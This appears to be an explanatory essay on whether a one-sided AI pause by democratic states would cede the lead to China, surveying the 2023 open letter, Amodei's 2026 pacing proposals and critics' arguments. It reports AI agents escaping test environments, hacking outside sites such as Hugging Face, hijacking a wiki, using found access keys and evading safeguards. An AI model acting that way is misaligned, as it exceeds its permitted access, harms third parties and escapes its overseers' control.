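# Would an AI pause by democratic states hand the lead to authoritarian rivals?

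## What the worry is and how it arose

An AI pause is a halt or slowdown in the development of more capable AI systems, meant to give safety work time to catch up. Because nearly all the companies it would bind are in the United States, critics often object that if the United States and its allies pause while China continues, China will overtake them, and that a world in which China has the strongest AI may be worse than one without a pause. American politicians raised this objection in March 2023, on the day of the first prominent call for a pause. In September 2026, President Donald Trump used it to reject a slowdown that the heads of several leading American AI companies had asked for.

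### The terms of the dispute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the newest version of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Its developer first trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, using very large amounts of data, until the model performs well. The developer then runs the trained model for customers, which is called inference. People who want a pause nearly always want to stop or slow training and the research that supports it, while leaving existing models in use.

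Training and running AI models both require compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Governments can also withhold it, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the competition into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications they build on those models, which might one day include manufacturing and weapons. A country can be well ahead in one of these and behind in another.

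"The lead" is a vague phrase. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities it refers to, how large it is and how long it lasts, and objects that writers go from a slightly better model to military domination without explaining how one leads to the other. A workable convention is to compare the best models and measure the gap in months. If the best Chinese model can do today what the best American model could do eight months ago, the American lead is eight months, with the United States as leader and China as follower. The catch-up time is how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up. It may be longer than the lead, because a follower that has been learning from the leader's work could slow down once there is nothing new to learn from.

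A pause could be a full halt, in which developers stop training stronger models, or a milder slowdown called pacing, in which frontier research continues below full speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

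Pauses also differ in who takes part. In a joint pause, the United States and China would both take part, on terms each could verify. In a one-sided pause, democratic states would halt or slow AI development without their rivals joining them. Pacing is also one-sided as long as only American companies practise it.

A one-sided pause may have a displacement effect, meaning that AI development, or the lead in it, shifts to states that did not pause. Researchers and investors might leave for places where work continues. Even if none of them left, Chinese companies could take the lead just by keeping their previous pace. The worry is that this effect would outweigh whatever the pause does for the safety of American systems.

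### The objection as a chain

Set out in full, the objection has four claims:

1. Democratic states halt or slow their frontier AI development.
2. The rival does not.
3. The rival therefore gains the lead.
4. The rival's lead is worse than what the pause prevented.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, raised this worry with three witnesses at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023. He thought "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us" posed a greater risk than the risk to society that pause supporters had cited, and he added that those competitors seemed less concerned about the ethics of the technology. One of the witnesses, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, raised a political concern. China had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics, and Sankar thought it would be highly problematic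 if such models became the world's standard.

Rounds and Sankar had somewhat different harms in mind. A careless rival might suffer a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. That is the same disaster many pause supporters want to prevent, only in another country. A rival that kept control of its systems might instead use them to dominate others. Someone can believe in either danger without believing in the other, and evidence about Chinese safety practice is mostly relevant to the first.

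Each step of the argument can also fail on its own. Rounds had earlier warned that a six-month pause could leave the United States at a disadvantage of six months to a year. That follows only if the two countries start roughly level. A country that is a year ahead and pauses for six months will still be six months ahead, provided the follower does not speed up in the meantime. So the third claim depends on how long the pause lasts and on whether the rival joins it.

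Three quantities decide whether the objection succeeds. The first is the safety gained, meaning how much the pause lowers the chance of a disaster with the leader's own systems, which depends heavily on what people do with the time. The second is how much the pause raises the chance of losing the lead, since a leader can also lose it without pausing. The third is how much worse the outcome would be if the leader lost the lead than if it kept it. The objection holds when the added chance of losing the lead, weighted by that harm, is greater than the safety gained. People in this debate seldom estimate all three, and they often treat one as so large or so small that the others hardly matter.

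### The 2023 letter and the first replies

The public argument began on 29 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI development could continue. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. But the letter does not mention China or explain how to include Chinese developers.

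Critics immediately pointed to that gap. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, published the same day, Rounds said that unless the Chinese Communist Party showed evidence of doing the same, the United States would be restricting only itself. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, expected "unscrupulous actors" and adversaries to carry on regardless. The reaction did not yet follow party lines, though. JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, said that if people who knew the industry this well were urging caution, he was inclined to agree.

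The next day General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, warned a congressional subcommittee about the effects of a pause, MeriTalk reported. A week later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that a six-month pause "will simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview he said that people might be understating the dangers of AI.

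At the April hearing, the witnesses also doubted that a pause would improve safety. Sankar asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage ceded to the adversary. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, found it unclear how the United States would use the time, and considered a verifiable international pause "close to impossible". But he thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity, because new AI-designed cyber and biological weapons would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with its technology. On that reasoning, a pause could protect part of the lead if the laboratories used it to improve their security.

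The second claim also met an early challenge. On 11 April 2023, Fortune (2023) recalled Schmidt's warning and then pointed to new Chinese rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. China was restraining its own industry just as American critics were predicting that it would not. A security review before release is not the same as a halt in training, but the rules made it doubtful from the start that Beijing would leave its companies unrestricted.

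The six-month pause never happened, but the objection to it became a regular part of the debate. Alexander's survey of that year's arguments, *Pause For Thought*, includes, under the heading "burning timeline in a race", the argument that an American pause would use up America's lead.

### The September 2026 debate

The next large push for a slowdown came from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Early that month, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Alignment is the problem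 of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, a reason unrelated to China. Studying them for this, he wrote, was like doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He was also alarmed by how fast AI had begun to help build its successors, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He changed his mind mainly because he thought a pause would now do more for safety, and he still regarded AI in the hands of authoritarian powers as a grave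 danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

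Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Stanciuc observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together build most of the frontier models with which the United States is competing against China. A real slowdown in democratic states, the first link of the chain, had been a remote prospect in 2023, but now the people who could bring it about were asking for it.

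Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins with AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. He said guardrails were possible, but that the people calling for them were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 14 September he called the matter a hoax in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also considered the risks overblown. Trump therefore saw little reason to pause, since he expected very great harm from losing the lead and almost no gain in safety from pausing.

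Some of the opposition had little to do with China. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspected "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to secure rules that would hold back newer rivals. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained that voluntary restraint might achieve little because almost as much risk remains if one major developer does not slow down. The same reasoning applies to countries. It is half of the worry about China, and the other half is about who ends up ahead.

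Beijing rejected the proposal too. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry could point to the essay's call for Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

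### Who asks for a one-sided pause

Very few people propose a unilateral pause, at least as a lasting policy. Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published in March 2026, makes this point. A supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent answers that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter then suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat, or that a pause might deprive the world of too many of AI's benefits. Each time, the opponent goes back to the unilateral pause, which nobody in the conversation has proposed.

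Supporters of a pause say that almost nobody wants a unilateral one, and they quote the main campaigners. The activist group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

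Alexander is right about the main demand, but PauseAI has also called for countries to pause on their own. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) states that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause right now. In the next paragraph, PauseAI concedes that no country can be expected to give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not follow, so it says the pause must be global. The proposal presents a one-sided pause as a first step and a moral duty, and a treaty as the actual remedy.

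Eli Lifland (2026) proposed a more definite plan of this kind in December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development unilaterally as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland was replying to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) had just called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

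The objection still has some force against people who want only a joint pause. If China signed an agreement and secretly broke it, the United States would be pausing alone without having chosen to, and might not notice for some time. Matheny's doubt about verification therefore matters more to the campaigners' actual proposal than Schmidt's remark does.

The worry also applies to Amodei's plan. Its second step binds only companies in democratic countries, so until the third step succeeds, his pacing is a mild one-sided pause. Four days after the essay appeared, Leavy (2026) attacked the plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, making the same argument against pacing that Schmidt had made against a halt. Amodei's answer is that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

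## The case that a pause by democracies alone does net harm

A one-sided pause might achieve nothing, because the same dangerous systems would appear a little later in China. Many opponents go further and think it would leave the world in more danger than no pause would. Some of their reasons would hold even if China had no wish to dominate anyone.

### Who makes the case

Eight days after the 2023 open letter, Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would not pause and would use the time to gain a strategic advantage. Richards pointed to China's plan to become the global leader in AI, the recent release of a chatbot by China's Baidu, and a promise by Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to cooperate on AI. These facts show that China wanted to lead, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do once the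 United States had stopped, since a follower that no longer fears falling further behind has less reason to hurry.

In September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, with serious consequences for national security, but he also wanted independent auditors and more openness from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

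Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps run the administration's AI policy, said in June that the "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quoted him saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. Someone who believes that literally will give up almost any amount of safety to keep the lead.

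Yet Johnson told reporters that the companies should slow down if they wanted to, and Bessent said the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is hard to reconcile with a fear of being displaced by China, because China would gain as much from a halt that the leading American companies chose as from one that Congress ordered. Perhaps neither man expects the companies to stop. Both also had objections unrelated to China. Johnson worried that regulation would smother innovation, and Bessent refused to let the government take over the companies' responsibility for what they build.

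People outside government have made fuller arguments. One of the earliest is *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose wrote for an online debate about pausing. Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause, arguing that the powers needed to police it could produce a permanent tyranny, but the essay's predictions are about a pause by only some Western countries. By contrast, Carl Shulman, who has long researched catastrophic risk from AI, supports international agreements to restrain AI but objects to the United States stopping before it has one.

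### A rival overtakes

The simplest way a pause could do harm requires no change in the rival's behaviour. The rival keeps developing AI while the leader pauses, and takes the lead if the pause lasts longer than the rival needs to catch up. If the pause ends sooner, *Pause For Thought* says the Americans are "exactly where we were before", except that China has narrowed the gap.

Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to spend more on AI research, hoping to leap ahead while they had the chance. But Belrose assumed that capabilities in those countries would improve "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". So even on the assumptions of a firm opponent of a pause, a month of pause would shorten the lead by less than a month.

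Leavy applies the argument to a different kind of lead. He thinks a country can win either by being first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or by owning the models on which everyone else builds. The second route depends on open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. Leavy thinks China is already ahead in these models, and cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese family. Amodei's plan calls for tests before release and for an owner who can withdraw a model that goes wrong. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it, so Leavy expects the plan to stifle American open-weight models and leave developing countries to build on Chinese ones.

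This harm is real, but it comes from the conditions on release, so it would arise even if American research never slowed down. A pause in training that left the release rules alone would not produce it in the same way. Download counts are also a poor guide to who will build the most capable model, because they measure how widely people use a model.

### The work moves elsewhere

AI development can also move out of the pausing countries, even if no existing rival is close behind. Belrose describes several ways this could happen. Researchers could join laboratories in countries without a pause, and might be able to do so remotely. Illegal laboratories could stay in the pausing country and train their models on hardware abroad, where inspectors would not find it. Foreign governments would try to attract the investment displaced by the pause.

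Belrose is mainly concerned about who would move. The researchers who left would tend to be those least worried about safety, and an illegal laboratory would presumably be less careful than a legal one. *Pause For Thought* similarly argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. So a pause could reduce the total amount of frontier research while leaving a larger share of it to less careful people. This would increase the danger only if the loss of care outweighed the reduction in research, and Belrose does not try to compare the two.

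Belrose names no earlier industry that moved in this way, and concedes that some of the essay's predictions are probably wrong. If work moved from the United States to Britain or Japan, those countries could join the pause, so relocation is a stronger objection to a pause by one democracy than to a pause by all of them. Chips are also easier to hold back than people, and the United States already restricts their export. Belrose would answer that training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller, so a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. That is a good reason to doubt a long pause, but not much reason to doubt a six-month one.

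### A closer race leaves less room for safety

Shulman considers this the most important argument. He made it in reply to Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), a forum essay arguing that AI as capable as people is not inevitable. Shulman complained that Sharpe had cited him but left out his main point, which was about slack (the time a leader can spend on safety without being overtaken).

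Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and finds that its newest model deceives its testers. It can spend three months on the problem and still be ahead. If the lead is one month, the same three months put it behind, so its managers will be tempted to patch the model and carry on. The follower, now close enough to win, is under the same pressure. A pause that cuts the lead from eight months to one therefore makes both countries less careful just as their systems become more dangerous.

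Shulman points out that the American and Chinese governments both have the power to stop their own companies from recklessly building an AI that might overthrow the government. But a government with a foreign rival close behind would have to be far more convinced of the danger before it used that power.

Another participant in the exchange suggested three ways this could fail. The country that kept going might gain a lead so large that it had more slack than anyone before it. It might relax and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third but expected the gap to close anyway. Sharpe agreed that a pause was useful only if everyone joined it.

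Opponents of a pause warn of both a large Chinese lead and a desperate, close race, but these outcomes follow from pauses of different lengths, and opponents rarely say which length they mean. A pause long enough to put China far ahead also gives China plenty of time to be careful, if it wants to be. The race is closest when a pause ends with the two countries level.

Belrose also argues that ending the pause could be dangerous. As rivals abroad catch up, political pressure grows to lift the restrictions quickly. Meanwhile, chips keep improving. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, making it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If developers could suddenly use all of this on larger models, capabilities might jump, leaving little time to notice and correct faults. Researchers call this unused computing power a hardware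 overhang.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, one year adds only about 32 per cent. A country whose lead is measured in months could hardly sustain a one-sided pause for ten years, so the figures of 16 and 256 are relevant to long international pauses instead. The political deadline also applies to a short pause. Belrose's bleakest prediction may apply too, that countries which had paused would be tempted to go to war with those that had not, before those countries' research advanced too far.

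### The pausing side loses its bargaining power

Even someone whose final goal is a treaty may want to keep racing until China signs it. Bessent gave the reasoning in his June speech. According to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), he said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to keep its lead. A follower has reason to negotiate if it expects to fall further behind otherwise. Once the leader stops, the follower can catch up just by waiting, and the leader has already made the main concession it could have offered.

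Shulman compares a pause by democracies alone to one-sided nuclear disarmament. He favours treaties that reduce nuclear arsenals, but would oppose NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons immediately and by itself, because Russia and China could then extort concessions from NATO's members, and the remaining nuclear states could still fight a nuclear war. He doesn't object to small one-sided cuts made in good faith if they leave enough weapons to deter an attack. He thinks letting rivals draw level in AI would be a far greater sacrifice than such cuts.

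The comparison overstates the loss in one respect. A country that scraps its warheads has none left, whereas a country that stops training new models keeps its existing models, chips and researchers, and can start again. A closer match would be NATO freezing its arsenal while Russia and China went on building. NATO could tolerate that for as long as its old weapons still deterred attack, so the length of the freeze would matter a great deal. In Shulman's defence, the leader would not get back the months it lost by pausing.

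Bessent's explanation of China's motives is also open to doubt, partly because he later gave another. In October he said that China had not realised how powerful its own open models were, and that an incident in which one of them sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change its mind (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). If Beijing is negotiating because it fears its own systems, it might keep talking whether or not the United States leads.

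A large lead can make an offer to slow down look insincere. In Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. So far the American lead has coincided with talks, but neither side has promised restraint. The dialogue Bessent described in November covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow AI development.

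Shulman's more general warning is harder to answer. He asks campaigners to consider what happens if they fail, and to be wary of intermediate steps that make a treaty only slightly more likely but make matters much worse without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing first raises the chance of a treaty from 20 to 25 per cent. Pausing first then helps in the extra 5 per cent of cases, but the lost lead does harm in the 75 per cent where no treaty follows. Pausing first is still right if the benefit of a treaty is more than fifteen times the harm from the lost lead. Lifland's plan to pause before negotiating is a gamble of this kind, although he limits the harm by having the United States resume if the talks fail.

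### An early pause spends the lead too soon

According to the timing argument, a leader that is eight months ahead can pause for roughly eight months in total before a rival overtakes it. If it pauses for six months now, it can pause for only two later. It should therefore wait until a month of safety work is most valuable, which is probably when models are advanced enough for researchers to study how dangerous systems behave, but not yet too powerful to control.

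Shulman applied this argument to the 2023 letter. The letter addressed the whole world, but in practice its threshold affected only the leading American laboratory, and it would not have interrupted China's efforts to improve its chips and algorithms. He accepted that a follower slows down without the leader's work to copy, but argued that this happens mostly early on, when slower progress matters less.

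Belrose thinks early safety work achieves little because researchers need strong models to test their ideas on. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and mostly produced theory. Belrose thinks this theory did very little good and may have done harm. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

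This is an argument about when to pause, and anyone who accepts it should favour a pause at some point. Amodei made much the same argument in 2023, and by 2026 he had concluded that the models were now worth studying. If a follower is gaining ground, the time available for a pause shrinks even if the leader never pauses, so waiting too long could leave none. No one will know for certain when the best moment has come, and that moment may be short if AI is speeding up its own development.

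### What the case assumes

Every version of the case requires that a rival keeps working, that the pause lasts long enough to use up most of the lead, and that the gain in safety is too small to make up for the harm. Belrose has been optimistic about alignment from the start, and so can assume that the gain is small. This is harder for Shulman to assume because he takes the danger from AI seriously, so his case depends more on timing and on how close the race becomes.

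Johnson, Richards and Leavy do not say how many months the United States could pause without losing its lead. In the October interview that Brown reported, Bessent said Chinese models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, but converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast each side is moving. Belrose calculates the growth in hardware but gives no probability that a rival would overtake. Belrose concludes by comparing two imagined futures and is "more afraid" of the one with a pause.

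The arguments from slack and timing also assume that a leading country that does not pause now will use its lead for safety later. If it keeps its eight-month lead over China but continues to race, the lead does not make it any safer. Bessent says his aim is "safe acceleration", and he leaves the decision to slow down to the laboratories. Competition among American companies could use up the slack just as Chinese competition would, and neither Johnson nor Bessent has said what would make the government call for a pause later.

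## The case that democracies can slow down within their lead

Amodei shares his opponents' main fear, and in a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, and if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Yet Amodei wants American companies to slow down. The two positions are compatible as long as the time a country devotes to safety doesn't exceed its lead.

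### How the budget works

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and the follower moves as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after eight months. If the leader runs at half speed instead, it loses half a month of its lead each month, so the follower catches up after sixteen months. By then the leader has made eight months' worth of full-speed progress, which puts it eight months behind where it would have been. Either way, the leader can delay its progress by the length of its lead before the follower catches up.

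The leader can delay for longer if the follower is slower. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and the follower makes three quarters of a month's progress each month, measured at the leader's full speed. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in almost 11 months. If the leader runs at half speed instead, its lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so the lead lasts 32 months and allows a delay of 16. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(r − s) months and allows a delay of (1 − s) × L/(r − s) months, where s is the leader's speed and r is the follower's, both as fractions of the leader's full speed. If the leader slows only to the follower's speed, it never uses up its lead.

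Pacing gives more delay than a halt whenever the follower is slower than the leader was. This supports Amodei's milder version, though the argument assumes that both speeds stay constant.

### What Amodei would spend it on

Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside the companies, because no company can rely on its competitors' restraint unless somebody checks it. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, is the one that uses up the lead. Amodei limits this slowdown to the size of the lead American companies hold over Chinese projects, because slowing by more could let those projects pull ahead. The third step, global coordination, could lift this limit, since a rival that had also slowed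 down would no longer be gaining.

The sequel of 30 November 2026 outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers could block a model's release or its training.
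- Embedded evaluators, the first step of the September plan, would become a legal requirement.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build the next ones. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

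It is hard to say how much of the lead this would use. By Parekh's account, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, estimates the delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of models before AI escapes its makers' control, and no progress during each wait. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own would then add up to 84 days, and the legal wait that Amodei proposes would add up to between 360 and 540 days, which could use up the whole lead. The actual delay would be much shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

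A larger difficulty is that the lead may be shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If China advances at the pace America kept before slowing down, a lead of six to twelve months can't provide two years. It can provide one only if the lead is at the top of his range and the United States uses all of it. The rest would have to come from a wider lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement with Beijing. This may be why his sequel asks for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

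### The same budget inside a company

Anthropic has already started to slow down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

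Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed this out and attributed the difference to the pressure on laboratories to keep releasing models. The budget argument gives much the same explanation, with another American company as the rival. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, it can wait only two months before losing that lead, however far behind China is. If all the American laboratories waited 90 days together, none would lose ground to another, and the only lead at stake would be the one over China.

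Häggström concludes that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and the others will do the same. He thinks this is morally indefensible, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic did accept the six-week delay without a matching promise from anyone, so its restraint does not depend entirely on others doing the same. Still, the short wait suggests that it will do much less alone than under a common rule. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but he does promise, without mentioning competitors, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

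Voluntary commitments also need someone to enforce them. Karpf (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) rejects the comparison with banking because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators at METR, the nonprofit now working inside Anthropic, have no such power. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. The proposed law would provide those penalties, or at least the power to block a model, but Congress would have to pass it first.

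### Restraint in return for restraint

Some conservatives also think the United States has room to slow down, but they put more weight on what China does in the meantime. Four days after Amodei's first essay, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) by the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands. Brands argued that if the United States is considering pausing or pacing AI development, it also needs to get serious about ensuring that China restrains itself in return.

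Amodei would let democracies begin alone, whereas Brands would make any decision to slow down depend partly on Chinese restraint. Brands's approach is safer for preserving the lead. If both countries drop to half speed, the eight-month lead stays at eight months for as long as the arrangement holds, and the leader can spend two years on safety if it needs to.

A matched slowdown of that kind also keeps China in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a deal that keeps it there permanently, so Washington must be ready to threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, the United States may have to either give up part of its lead to secure the restraint Brands asks for or spend some time pressuring China to agree. In the second case, the United States would be slowing down alone while it bargained,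 and Amodei's limit would apply again.

### Whether pacing costs much speed

All this assumes that a month of slowdown means a month of lost progress. Parrack (2026) doubts this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought. Parrack takes the safety benefits of pacing as given and asks only whether the United States can pace development without losing its lead. One form of pacing would cap the compute that laboratories use for research while letting them continue to deploy AI.

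Parrack first argues that racing leads to accidents that slow developers down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and pulled US census data using access keys they had found online. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack reckons that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set the company back by weeks to months. Rao (2026) expresses the same idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

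Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training earlier, after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked outside sites. Both companies had largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards.

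But avoiding stoppages saves only enough time for a modest slowdown. A company that loses one month in twelve to stoppages could work about 8 per cent slower all year and finish in the same place, if the slower pace prevented every stoppage. If it loses three months, it could work 25 per cent slower, which is still far from half speed. Also, most of Parrack's examples come from one company. When OpenAI stops and Anthropic does not, the American lead may hardly change, because it depends on the best American model, whoever builds it. Parrack says only that pacing "may" reduce speed slightly or not at all, which seems about right for mild pacing but too hopeful for anything stronger.

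The second argument is that time spent on security could leave the leader further ahead than racing would. If China copies an American model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or learns the methods behind it, much or all of the lead could disappear almost at once. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, writes that the laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help. Matheny made a similar point in 2023.

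A pause can increase the lead a country expects to keep if it reduces the risk of theft enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is eight months ahead and has an even chance of losing the whole lead to theft. Its expected lead is four months. If a six-week pause cuts the chance of theft to 30 per cent, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of keeping about 6.6 months, so its expected lead rises to 4.6 months. If the pause cuts the chance only to 45 per cent, the expected lead falls to about 3.6 months, and the leader would do better not to pause.

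Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial test. Amodei said it had helped the company move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of repair work for six weeks, but the count alone does not measure how much harder it has become for a foreign intelligence service to steal a model.

Parrack is confident mainly because the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which matters more in the long run than a few months' lead in research. Extra compute speeds up research, so the United States could regain some of the lead it lost by slowing down. If so, it could slow down by more months in total than its current lead, and the limit should depend on how quickly it can recover as well as on how far ahead it is.

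### A lead that is hard to measure

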